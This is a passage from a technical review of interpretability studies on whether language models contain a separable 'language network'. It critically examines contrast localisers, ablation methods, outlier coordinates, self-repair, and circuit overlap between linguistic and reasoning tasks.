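(The value 0.000 is rounded.) The smallest sets beat random ones on both datasets. At 1%, the size that defines the "language network" in the rest of the study, neither dataset shows a significant advantage. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that the two sets are equally good, but the trend would make sense if information that predicts brain activity is spread widely through the stream. In that case, 41 random coordinates would miss most of it, while 1,311 would capture enough for the regression to reconstruct the rest. The localiser would then find coordinates where the information is concentrated, but others would carry it too.

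A match to the brain may not indicate language ability, because networks with random weights achieve a fair part of it. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found that untrained models keep about 50% of the alignment of trained ones, even when the held-out sentences come from entirely different topics. They also followed eight Pythia models through training. Alignment stayed near the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off. It tracked scores on BLiMP and SyntaxGym more closely than scores on reasoning and world knowledge. The learned part of the match therefore seems related to formal competence, but a correlation across training can't show which coordinates are responsible.

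### What the contrast isolates

Sentences and lists of non-words also differ in ways that have little to do with grammar or meaning. Many models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by merging letter sequences that often occur together. A common word usually becomes one token, while a non-word breaks into several. Because every input is cut to 12 tokens, the model receives almost all of a 12-word sentence but probably half or less of a string of 12 non-words. The tokens also differ in frequency, and those in a sentence are easier to predict from the ones before. A coordinate that tracked frequency or predictability could get a high t without contributing to syntax.

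Word lists partly control for this. They contain the same words as the sentences, so frequency and tokenisation stay nearly the same, and a weaker response to them has to come from the order of the words. But a network that has never learned any syntax shows the same pattern, so the weaker response is not good evidence of sensitivity to syntax.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, built a network from a single attention block with random weights, applied twice. Only the tokeniser contained information about English. They used the same contrast between sentences and non-words to select 4,096 units, and these units reproduced the brain's profile across all four kinds of text, while random units from the network did not. The match also disappeared when they replaced the BPE tokeniser with one that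 treats every word as a single token.

The untrained network is the most serious evidence against reading the response profile as a sign of language competence. The contrast and BPE together were enough to produce units that look language-selective, and word order affected these units even though the network had learned no rules of word order. This may be because the recordings come from the last token, and scrambling a sentence changes which word comes last. Trained models may well have units that do more than this, but the response profile isn't enough to identify them.

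AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret the untrained network more positively, suggesting that the brain's language system may itself be a simple, generic encoder that passes useful features to other systems. To support this, they fed the untrained features to one trainable transformer layer and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 30.48 with the network's final output as input and 22.17 with the localised units. The localiser evidently picks out informative features, but features can be useful to a layer that later learns a language without being part of a language ability that already exists.

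Two other studies change the control condition. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* contrasts grammatical sentences with ungrammatical partners, and *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) does the same in bilingual models, using BLiMP's minimal pairs and keeping the top 5% of neurons in each module. The two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so differences in word frequency and tokenisation mostly cancel out. Differences in predictability remain, because a model that knows the rule normally gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The contrast is also a narrower test, because units that respond to an agreement error are not necessarily the ones that respond to well-formed language in general. A unit that contributed equally to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would never be selected.

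AlKhamissi and colleagues matched their two conditions for length. A stricter localiser would also match them for token frequency, number of tokens and average surprisal, and then check whether the same coordinates still ranked highest. Until someone makes this comparison, it is safer to say that the coordinates respond more to sentences than to non-words than to call them "language units".

### Selectivity and importance

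Even a perfect contrast would measure only how units respond, and research on image classifiers has shown that this can be a poor guide to how much they contribute to performance. Morcos and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly individual units preferred one class of picture and then ablated them. The strength of a unit's preference poorly predicted how much accuracy fell without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity. Networks could lose much of their selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, and increasing selectivity reduced their accuracy.

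A selective unit can be unimportant because later layers make little use of it, because other units carry the same information, as in the LSTM, or because its activity is tiny, like that of coordinate B.

Ablating the localised language coordinates damages language far more than ablating random ones, so they pass at least the basic test. The same kind of localiser did much worse for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) and mathematics. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied it to 11 language models and five models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for theory of mind, they contrasted stories about a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph, and for mathematics they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They then set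 the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the bottom 1% and random sets.

Removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. Removing the units from the mathematics contrast also reduced theory-of-mind performance more than removing those from the theory-of-mind contrast.

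The stimuli may partly explain this. The theory-of-mind contrast used only ten stories of each kind, and the sums involved only addition and subtraction. The bottom units may also be a worse control than they seem. If the ranking keeps the sign of t, the lowest units are the ones that respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, so they would still be arithmetic units. Jamaa and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their results call into question the causal relevance of contrast localisers. That seems right as a general warning, and it means that the success with language doesn't prove that the method works.

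A July 2026 study, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, gives reason for similar caution, with evidence closer to language. It compares the naming errors of damaged models with those of people with aphasia. Models with random units disturbed matched the patients' overall pattern as well as models with the same number of localised units disturbed. The errors depended more on the damage settings than on which units were damaged. The comparison covers only the pattern across the whole group of patients, so a finer analysis might still distinguish the two kinds of damage.

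Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, instead chose MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B by their estimated contribution to the output. They scaled each neuron's value from zero to its actual value in ten steps and measured at each step how steeply the probability of the predicted word's category (noun, verb, adjective or adverb) changed. They multiplied the average slope by the neuron's actual value to estimate its contribution, and kept neurons that contributed often and unevenly across the four categories.

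Disabling 1.1% of the neurons, chosen this way, changed the category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. Most of those changes were probably errors, because Saki Norouzi and colleagues used only unfinished sentences where the original text and ten completions by another language model all agreed on the category. They selected the neurons for their estimated influence on the next word's category, which makes the large effect less surprising.

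Different measures of contribution also give conflicting results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for Chinese-specific and English-specific neurons in 17 models, which ranked neurons by their activity multiplied by the gradient. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model. For the English neurons, the corresponding difference was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of the 17. The asymmetry between the two languages reversed under a different measure of contribution.

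## Necessity: what happens when selective units are removed

Ablation tests directly whether a unit is necessary. The next layer still requires an input, so the experimenter replaces the unit's output with some number, and the choice of number can change the result.

### What to put in a unit's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual choices. In the table, a(x) is the unit's value on input x.

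| Kind | a(x) becomes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero is a neutral value for this unit |
| Mean ablation | The average of a(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′ | The average is neutral, and whatever the reference inputs have in common can stay |
| Resample ablation | a(x′) for one x′ drawn at random from the reference set | A value from another input won't clash with the rest of the activity on x |

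Zero ablation relies on the least justified assumption, which is that zero is a neutral state for a part of a trained model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this.

The spread version of the toy network illustrates the problem. Its four MLP neurons each go to +0.25 after a plural subject and −0.25 after a singular one, and the network answers "are" when their sum is positive. Suppose neuron 1 is 10 higher, at 10.25 or 9.75, and the network subtracts 10 from the sum, so its answers don't change. Setting neuron 1 to its mean of 10 leaves sums of +0.75 and −0.75, so accuracy stays at 100%. Setting it to zero gives −9.25 and −10.75, so the network always answers "is" and accuracy falls to 50%. Neuron 1 still carries only a quarter of the information about number, but when it is zeroed the network still subtracts 10, which outweighs the other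 three neurons.

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the false signal "spoofing". To separate the two, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least damage. Any other replacement chosen without regard to the input can't do less damage, because its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. If it does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing.

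They measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Spoofing therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the typical damage from zero ablation. These figures describe whole components of a small model on one task, so the exact proportions may not hold for single residual-stream coordinates.

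Mean ablation can have the opposite problem and remove too little. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve what is constant. This is useful for studying a subject's number without disturbing the rest of grammar, but it is a drawback when testing a supposed language network. Coordinate B, from the earlier example, averaged 0.7 on sentences and 0.5 on non-words. Ablating it to its mean over sentences would hold it at 0.7, so the difference for which it was selected would remain. Setting it to zero would put it 3.5 standard deviations below that mean. Holding it at 0.5, its mean on non-words, would remove the response to sentences while keeping the coordinate within its usual range.

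### Removing the localised coordinates

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the residual-stream coordinates that their localiser ranked highest, in ten models and at four sizes from 0.125% to 1%. For comparison, they ablated random sets of unselected coordinates of the same size and averaged the results over three draws. Hanna and colleagues describe the method as zero ablation.

Some of the damage is obvious from the output. An intact Mistral 7B continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still does so after a random 1% of its coordinates are removed. When the top 1% are removed instead, it repeats the word "fool".

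Raw BLiMP scores make the damage look smaller than it is, because guessing gives 50%. A better measure is the share of the above-chance score that the model loses:

share lost = (intact score − ablated score) / (intact score − 50)

Removing the top 0.125% of units lowers Gemma-2B's score from 81.14 to 56.34, a loss of 24.80 of its 31.14 points above 50, or about 80%. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's score falls only from 81.90 to 79.60, a loss of about 7% of its points above 50.

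| Model | Intact BLiMP score | Share lost, top 0.125% | Share lost, top 1% | Share lost, random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 81.14 | 80% | 95% | 29% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 80.63 | 72% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemma-7B | 81.75 | 55% | 103% | 6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 85.63 | 53% | 83% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.44 | 24% | 65% | 3% |
| GPT2-Large | 83.55 | 20% | 52% | 3% |
| Falcon-7B | 80.35 | 15% | 82% | 1% |
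| LLaMA-2-13B | 84.82 | 10% | 96% | 4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.90 | 7% | 46% | 1% |
| GPT2-XL | 83.38 | 5% | 26% | 5% |

(Gemma-7B loses more than 100% because it ends up slightly below chance.)

At 1%, removing the selected coordinates does far more damage than removing random ones in every model, which is good evidence that the models depend on them. The results at 0.125% vary much more. Four models lose more than half of their above-chance score and four lose 15% or less. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a large average effect for this smallest set, but the average does not show this split. At 0.125%, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's SyntaxGym score rose slightly, from 80.05 to 80.25.

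The damage doesn't always build up gradually either. LLaMA-2-13B lost 29% of its above-chance BLiMP score without the top 0.25%, and 96% without the top 0.5%. These scores could mean that a few crucial coordinates rank between the two cutoffs, or that the model could compensate for the smaller loss but not the larger one.

Gemma-2B's random result is also odd. Removing a random 0.5% of coordinates lowered its above-chance score by less than 1%, but removing a random 1% lowered it by 29%. With only three draws, a single one could produce this average, for example if two had no effect and the third lowered the score by 86%. In any case, some coordinates that the localiser did not select matter a great deal in this model.

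The third benchmark, GLUE, is a collection of language-understanding tasks. Without the top 1% of units, models did much worse at judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive, but their performance fell less on two tasks that require inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may rely on other units.

### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues argue that these results don't establish a language network. Zeroing pushes a model's activity out of its normal range, so it can impair the model whatever role the units play. The localiser may make this worse. It looks for differences in activity, and some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so it may pick those units for their size alone. Models are so sensitive to these outliers that storing their values imprecisely severely degrades performance. On this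 view, AlKhamissi and colleagues may have found and removed outliers that every ability depends on.

Removing a few large coordinates could disturb all the others through the rescaling step before each block. In many models, this step divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its coordinates. Suppose that 10 of 4,096 coordinates have size 20 and the rest have size 1. The root mean square is then about 1.41. Zeroing the ten large coordinates lowers it to about 1.00, so the other 4,086 coordinates reach the next block 41% larger than usual.

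Research on outliers also gives a reason to doubt this localiser. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words, to how often tokens occur in the training text. Some outliers affected performance most in the middle layers, where the correlation with frequency was also strongest. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found outliers in the last layer of many modern language models and traced them to a tendency to predict common words. The remaining coordinates can outweigh this tendency when a less common word fits the context.

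An outlier that tracks token frequency could respond differently to sentences and non-words, and the localiser would then select it for a real difference that has little to do with grammar. This is an inference, since neither study of outliers used the language localiser.

### How far the replies go

If all of a coordinate's values were 20 times larger, the difference between its means and its standard deviations would both grow 20-fold, and t would stay the same. Size alone therefore can't get a coordinate selected, and Hanna and colleagues are wrong if they mean that it can. But outliers can still be selected. A coordinate that averaged 20.2 on sentences and 20.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have the same t as coordinate B, but zeroing it would remove about 20 from the stream, compared with 0.7 for B.

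Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a related control in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran their localiser separately on two halves of the data. The two sets it selected shared 1.03% of their coordinates, almost exactly the 1% expected by chance. With the real labels, the overlap was between 63% and 95%, depending on the grammatical rule. If the localiser selected outliers regardless of the contrast, the same ones should have appeared in both sets when the labels were random.

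AlKhamissi and colleagues rank coordinates with the same statistic, so the control is also good evidence that their method doesn't automatically select outliers. But the control can't rule out that the method selects an outlier that responds to token frequency, because token frequencies differ between sentences and non-words but are much the same in two random groups of grammatical sentences.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated their ablations using a mean instead of zero. The table gives the average drop in BLiMP accuracy, in percentage points, after they removed 1% of the coordinates.

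| Coordinates removed | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for the rule being tested | 7.61 | 7.88 |
| Random | 1.68 | 5.82 |
| Difference | 5.93 | 2.06 |

The selected coordinates still matter more than random ones, but about two thirds of their advantage disappears. The replacement value also seems to have been a single mean over all coordinates in all layers, which need not be typical of any one of them. In five of the seven models this mean was within about a thousandth of zero, so using it was nearly identical to zeroing the coordinates. The independent evidence therefore comes mainly from GPT2-XL and perhaps Gemma, and the extra damage from random coordinates presumably comes from the same models. This is weaker support than a successful replication would suggest, and it concerns a contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

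Even zero ablation becomes less informative with larger sets. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed 5% of the coordinates, accuracy fell by 15.17 points if the coordinates were selected and 12.72 points if they were random, so most of the damage had little to do with which coordinates they chose.

Both studies include Mistral 7B. Removing the 1% of coordinates selected for a given rule lowered its score on that rule by 12.7 points on average, while removing the 1% selected by contrasting sentences with non-words lowered its score across BLiMP by 21.6 points. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since the first set was chosen for the rule being tested. Part of the larger loss may be general damage to the model, though the rule-specific contrast could also miss some important coordinates.

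### What the random sets control for

AlKhamissi and colleagues drew their random sets from all the remaining coordinates and do not describe matching them to the selective units by layer, magnitude or variance, any of which could affect the comparison. Damage in an early layer passes through more layers than damage in a late one, so a set concentrated at certain depths could do more or less harm than one spread evenly. A random set also consists mostly of coordinates with ordinary magnitude and variance, which the selective units may not have.

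The random sets exclude every selected coordinate, so if the localiser picked up outliers, the control could not include them. The comparison shows that the selected coordinates matter more than ordinary ones, but not that they matter more than equally large ones.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) selects the parameters to remove in proportion across layers and components, and adds a random ablation for comparison. This avoids mistaking damage to one critical layer for the loss of a language ability, but it doesn't ensure that the selected and random parameters are similar in size.

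A stricter control for the language localiser would pair each selected coordinate with an unselected one from the same layer that has a similar mean magnitude and variance on ordinary text. The outlier objection would be largely right if ablating the partners did as much damage as ablating the selected coordinates, and would fail if ablating the partners did little damage. A researcher could also leave the largest selected coordinates intact and ablate only the rest.

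### When the selected units matter no more than others

Jamaa and colleagues found that units selected for theory of mind and mathematics mattered no more than the controls. They used 15 random sets per model rather than three, and they required the models to write out their answers, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that can no longer write coherently would fail the written test regardless of its ability to solve the problem, so severe general damage from removing the selected coordinates should have lowered the scores. Jamaa and colleagues' finding doesn't overturn the language results, where removing the selected sets clearly did more harm than removing random ones.

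AlKhamissi and colleagues had already found mixed results with these two localisers. Their mathematics questions have four options, so chance is 25%. Removing the coordinates selected for mathematics lowered Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct's score from 40.26% to 32.07%, a loss of over half of its above-chance score, while removing random coordinates did not lower it. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 37.84% to 35.72%, but removing random coordinates lowered its score almost as much, to 35.97%. Falcon-7B-Instruct did not decline, but this is uninformative because it started near chance, at 24.75%.

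### Why a small effect does not show irrelevance

The models barely affected by AlKhamissi and colleagues' smallest ablation may be redundant in the same way as the spread version of the toy network, which did not depend on any single neuron. Later layers in a transformer can also compensate for the damage by changing what they do.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence that names an athlete and ends with "plays the sport of", and recorded the logit (the score before softmax) of the model's top-ranked token. For each attention block, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the block's own output adds to that logit. They then replaced the block's output with its output on other prompts, let the later layers run, and measured how far the logit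 fell.

In most layers, ablating a block lowered the logit by less than the block's direct effect, even though one would expect a drop at least that large, since later layers lose both the block's contribution and any information they needed from it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally push down the model's top choice, did so less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

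The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units, so exposure to missing units during training doesn't explain the effect. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a small ablation effect is not good evidence that a component is unimportant, and add that the network may well withstand the loss of its more important components best.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families and sizes. They define self-repair as the gap between the expected and actual change in the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better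 without a head that had been helping.

Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Removing a head's output often shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling step before the final matrix divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda express the effect as:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Here r is the old scaling factor divided by the new one. If the original logit is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and r = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, rather than −0.5. The 2% increase in scale offsets nearly two fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

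The ablation method also affects this. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, r was above 1 in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a unit can therefore understate its importance as well as exaggerate it.

The experiments on self-repair concern attention blocks and heads, and they don't use minimal pairs. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed many residual-stream coordinates in many layers at once, which probably left less room for repair. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 7% without its top 0.125% of coordinates, about 164 of them, and 46% without the full 1%. The 7% loss still doesn't show that those 164 coordinates do little, because others may have compensated for them. Ablating the other 0.875% alone would test for compensation. If the two losses simply add up, this should cause a loss of about 39%.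 A much smaller loss would suggest that the first 164 coordinates can compensate for the others, and that their own small effect understates what they do.

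## Separation: whether language uses different units from reasoning

Separation is hard to test in a text-only model because the model receives every task through language. An experimenter can give a person with global aphasia a chessboard and watch the moves, without using words. If an ablation stops a model from understanding "Tom has three apples and buys two more", the model will get the total wrong even if the units that add numbers are intact, so damage to language can look like damage to other abilities. Hanna and colleagues note that neuroscientists can use pictures to find the brain areas that deal with events, whereas all the functional tasks in their own main experiments are presented in words.

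The ablations of localised residual-stream coordinates have this problem. Every GLUE task requires reading, so it is hard to tell why the losses on the inference tasks were smaller. The damaged Mistral 7B only repeats "fool", so its output can't be used to tell whether it can still reason. The localisers for mathematics and theory of mind don't settle the question either, because AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in four.

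Two later studies avoid some of the difficulty by finding the parts of a model that each task depends on and comparing those parts. They reach different conclusions, for reasons that depend on how they choose the parts.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model that preserves most of the model's performance on a task when the rest is ablated. In the main analysis by Hanna and colleagues, the graph's nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, plus the input and the final scores. Each component reads the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so an edge runs from every component to every later one, and a circuit is a set of these edges.

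Finding a circuit requires pairs of inputs with different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". It also requires a score, m, which for this task is the total probability of plural verbs minus the total probability of singular ones. To test a circuit, the experimenter runs the model on the first input but makes every edge outside the circuit carry its value from the second. If the circuit contains all the edges that matter, the model should still prefer "are". Faithfulness measures how far it does:

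F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the intact model's score on the first input, m₀ is its score when every edge carries values from the second input, and m_C is its score when only the edges outside the circuit do. If m is 0.4, m₀ is −0.4 and m_C is 0.28, then F is 0.68 / 0.8, or 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85% of the difference between m₀ and m.

Faithfulness tests whether a set of units is sufficient, which ordinary ablation does not. If removing some units ruins agreement, at least some of them were necessary, but the model may also depend on others that the experimenter never found.

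An agreement circuit is sufficient only in a limited sense. As with mean or resample ablation, whatever the two sentences share is left intact, including the information that a verb could come next. The circuit contains what the model needs to choose between "is" and "are", which is much less than it needs to process the sentence.

### Attribution patching

Replacing one edge at a time and measuring the effect would take one run of the model per edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from one run on each input and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For a single unit:

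estimated effect = (z′ − z) × g

Here z and z′ are the unit's values on the first and second inputs, and g is the gradient, or how steeply the score rises as the unit's value increases. If a neuron's value is 2.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and g is 0.1, replacing the first value with the second should change the score by −1.5 × 0.1 = −0.15.

A unit needs both factors to get a large estimate. The language localiser measures only something like the difference in activity.

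The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from 2.0 to 0.5, which is often false in a nonlinear network. Hanna and colleagues therefore compute the gradient at several points between the two inputs. They warn that the method still ranks edges better than it measures their effects.

### Reading an overlap score

Both studies measure overlap with the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union:

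J = units in both sets / units in either set

The Jaccard index (J) makes overlaps look smaller than one might expect. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with 229 in common contain 1,771 different neurons between them, so J is 229 / 1,771, or 12.9%, although each set shares 23% of its neurons with the other. For sets of equal size, the shared fraction is 2J / (1 + J).

Two sets of unequal size can't have a J of 1, even if one contains the other. The average agreement circuit in the study by Hanna and colleagues has 0.71% of the model's edges, while their largest circuit, for a task about coloured objects, has 3.00%. J for two circuits of those sizes could be at most about 0.24.

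### Formal and functional circuits in five models

Hanna and colleagues compared ten main tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and a Qwen model). None of the models had been trained to follow instructions.

| Kind of competence | Task | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are |
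| Formal | Gendered pronouns | "Maria said that" | she |
| Formal | Negative polarity | "The customer that the managers liked has" | never, rather than "ever" |
| Formal | Hypernymy (naming a category) | "Roses are a type of" | flower |
| Formal | Wug test (inflecting an invented word) | One "trult", then two | trults |
| Functional | Indirect object | Alice and Bob go to a shop, and Alice gives a bottle to | Bob |
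| Functional | Entity tracking | A list of boxes and their contents, then "Box F contains the" | apple |
| Functional | Coloured objects | A list of coloured objects, then a question about one | orange |
| Functional | Greater-than | A war that lasted from 1842 to 18 | 43 or later |
| Functional | Country and capital | "France, whose capital," | Paris |

For each task and model, they ranked the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effect and took the smallest top-ranked set with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

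The circuits show no clear division between language and the rest. If formal competence had its own network, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones, but the median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. It was also 0.11 between two functional tasks. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.15 would mean sharing about 26% of their edges, and 0.11 about 20%. Two random circuits that each held 2% of a model's edges would share only about 2% of those edges, so the circuits overlap well above chance.

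In some cases, the overlaps reflect what the tasks require. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country are almost the same task, and their circuits had an overlap of 0.43. The circuits for indirect objects, entity tracking and coloured objects, which all depend on keeping track of a situation, had an average overlap of 0.27. But when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by their patterns of overlap, greater-than was in the same group as agreement, negative polarity and the wug test, while hypernymy was grouped with the situation tasks.

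Hypernymy is also hard to classify under the theory, because knowing that a rose is a flower could count as word meaning or as knowledge about plants. Mahowald and colleagues operationalise formal competence as the computations that take place in the human language network, so strictly classifying a task would require brain data on that task.

### Does shared reading explain the overlap?

The text-only problem might explain why formal and functional circuits overlap. A functional task written in English has to be read, so its circuit might contain the formal circuits plus something extra. Hanna and colleagues tested this by measuring recall, the share of one circuit's edges that another circuit contains. The small circuits for agreement and pronouns were mostly inside the others, but those for hypernymy and negative polarity were not. Recall depended largely on size, since larger circuits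 contain more of any other circuit's edges.

They also added two tasks without any English. One was symbolic arithmetic, such as "25 + 3 =", which they ran only in Llama 3 8B because other models split numbers into tokens differently. In the other, Echo, the model had to repeat the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these two tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for formal tasks, nearly as much as the 0.11 for functional tasks in English. That figure should have been much lower if the overlap came mainly from reading English.

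Most of the edges shared by all the circuits connect one MLP block to another. Every MLP block appears in every circuit, which Hanna and colleagues call an MLP backbone. Removing the shared edges at least halved the circuits but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The backbone is limited evidence of shared processing, because each MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Agreement and arithmetic could both require the block in layer 20 but depend on different neurons inside it, and a graph with whole blocks as nodes can't distinguish that from both tasks using the same neurons.

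### Running one circuit on another task

Overlap also counts every edge equally, regardless of the size of its effect. Hanna and colleagues therefore measured cross-task faithfulness, or how well the circuit for one task performs another. To test the agreement circuit on hypernymy, they would give the model "Roses are a type of" and replace the values on all edges outside the agreement circuit with those from a sentence about diamonds. The score is how much of the model's preference for "flower" over "gem" remains.

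Here the formal and functional tasks did separate. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when a formal circuit performed another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit performed another functional task. When circuits performed tasks of the other kind, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the reverse. Grouping the tasks by which circuits performed them best produced three groups: the five formal tasks, the two capital tasks, and the remaining functional tasks.

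The pattern was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, or from what they call neurons, which are single coordinates of a component's output to the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The whole-component circuits for agreement and negative polarity each did fairly well on the other's task, and on the wug test and pronouns too. However, whole-component circuits contain about a quarter of the model, so they leave out much less of it.

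Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can diverge because a few edges may account for most of a circuit's effect on performance. Two circuits of 100 edges could have only 20 in common and still perform each other's tasks reasonably well if those 20 had the largest effects. Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure for this reason. They also acknowledge that a circuit can score well on a task by leaving out units that make the right answer less likely, so a high score doesn't prove that the circuit contains everything relevant.

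The larger difficulty is that the scores are low. The median is 0.11, so a typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. The formal tasks resemble one another more than they resemble reasoning, but these results do not appear to show a single language network.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They studied six instruction-tuned models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and divided the functional side into three domains, each corresponding to a different network in the human brain. They used eight language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tasks about the physical world and nine about other people's feelings, beliefs and social conduct. In one physical task, the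 model judges whether an object dropped into water floats or sinks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured brain responses to many of these tasks, so some of the assignments of tasks to domains are hypotheses.

They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer, then summed each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task. They kept the neurons that most strongly supported the correct answer, up to 0.1% of the total, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

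Two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, which means they shared about 23% of their top neurons. For tasks in different domains, the average overlap was 3.0%, or about 6% of their top neurons. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.1%. In the smallest model, Mistral-Small-24B, two tasks in the same domain shared roughly 260 of their 1,311 top neurons and tasks in different domains shared about 80, whereas one or two would be expected by chance. "Largely distinct" is therefore a fair description of the domains, but they share more neurons than chance would explain.

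Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect performance by replacing the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model performed a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain, compared with 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Overlap with same domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in same domain | Loss on other domains |
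|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.46 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The overall averages are weighted towards formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Giving each domain equal weight would lower the average loss within a domain from 25.9 to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the last two columns isn't statistically significant.

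Language is the most separate of the four domains. Replacing the neurons selected for language hardly affects reasoning, and replacing those selected for other domains lowers language scores by only 0.38 points. This is a double dissociation in which each kind of damage leaves the other ability largely intact, unlike in Plaut and Shallice's network. It also answers part of the outlier objection. Han and colleagues selected every domain's neurons by the same rule. If that rule only picked out neurons that every domain depends on, replacing one domain's neurons would also have lowered scores in the others.

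### Could the tasks themselves produce the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain have similar wording, so a network that represented only what the prompts were about might group them the same way. Han and colleagues ran their analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), which does well on the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. It answered both versions of a reasoning problem correctly only 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, because it tended to give both versions the same answer.

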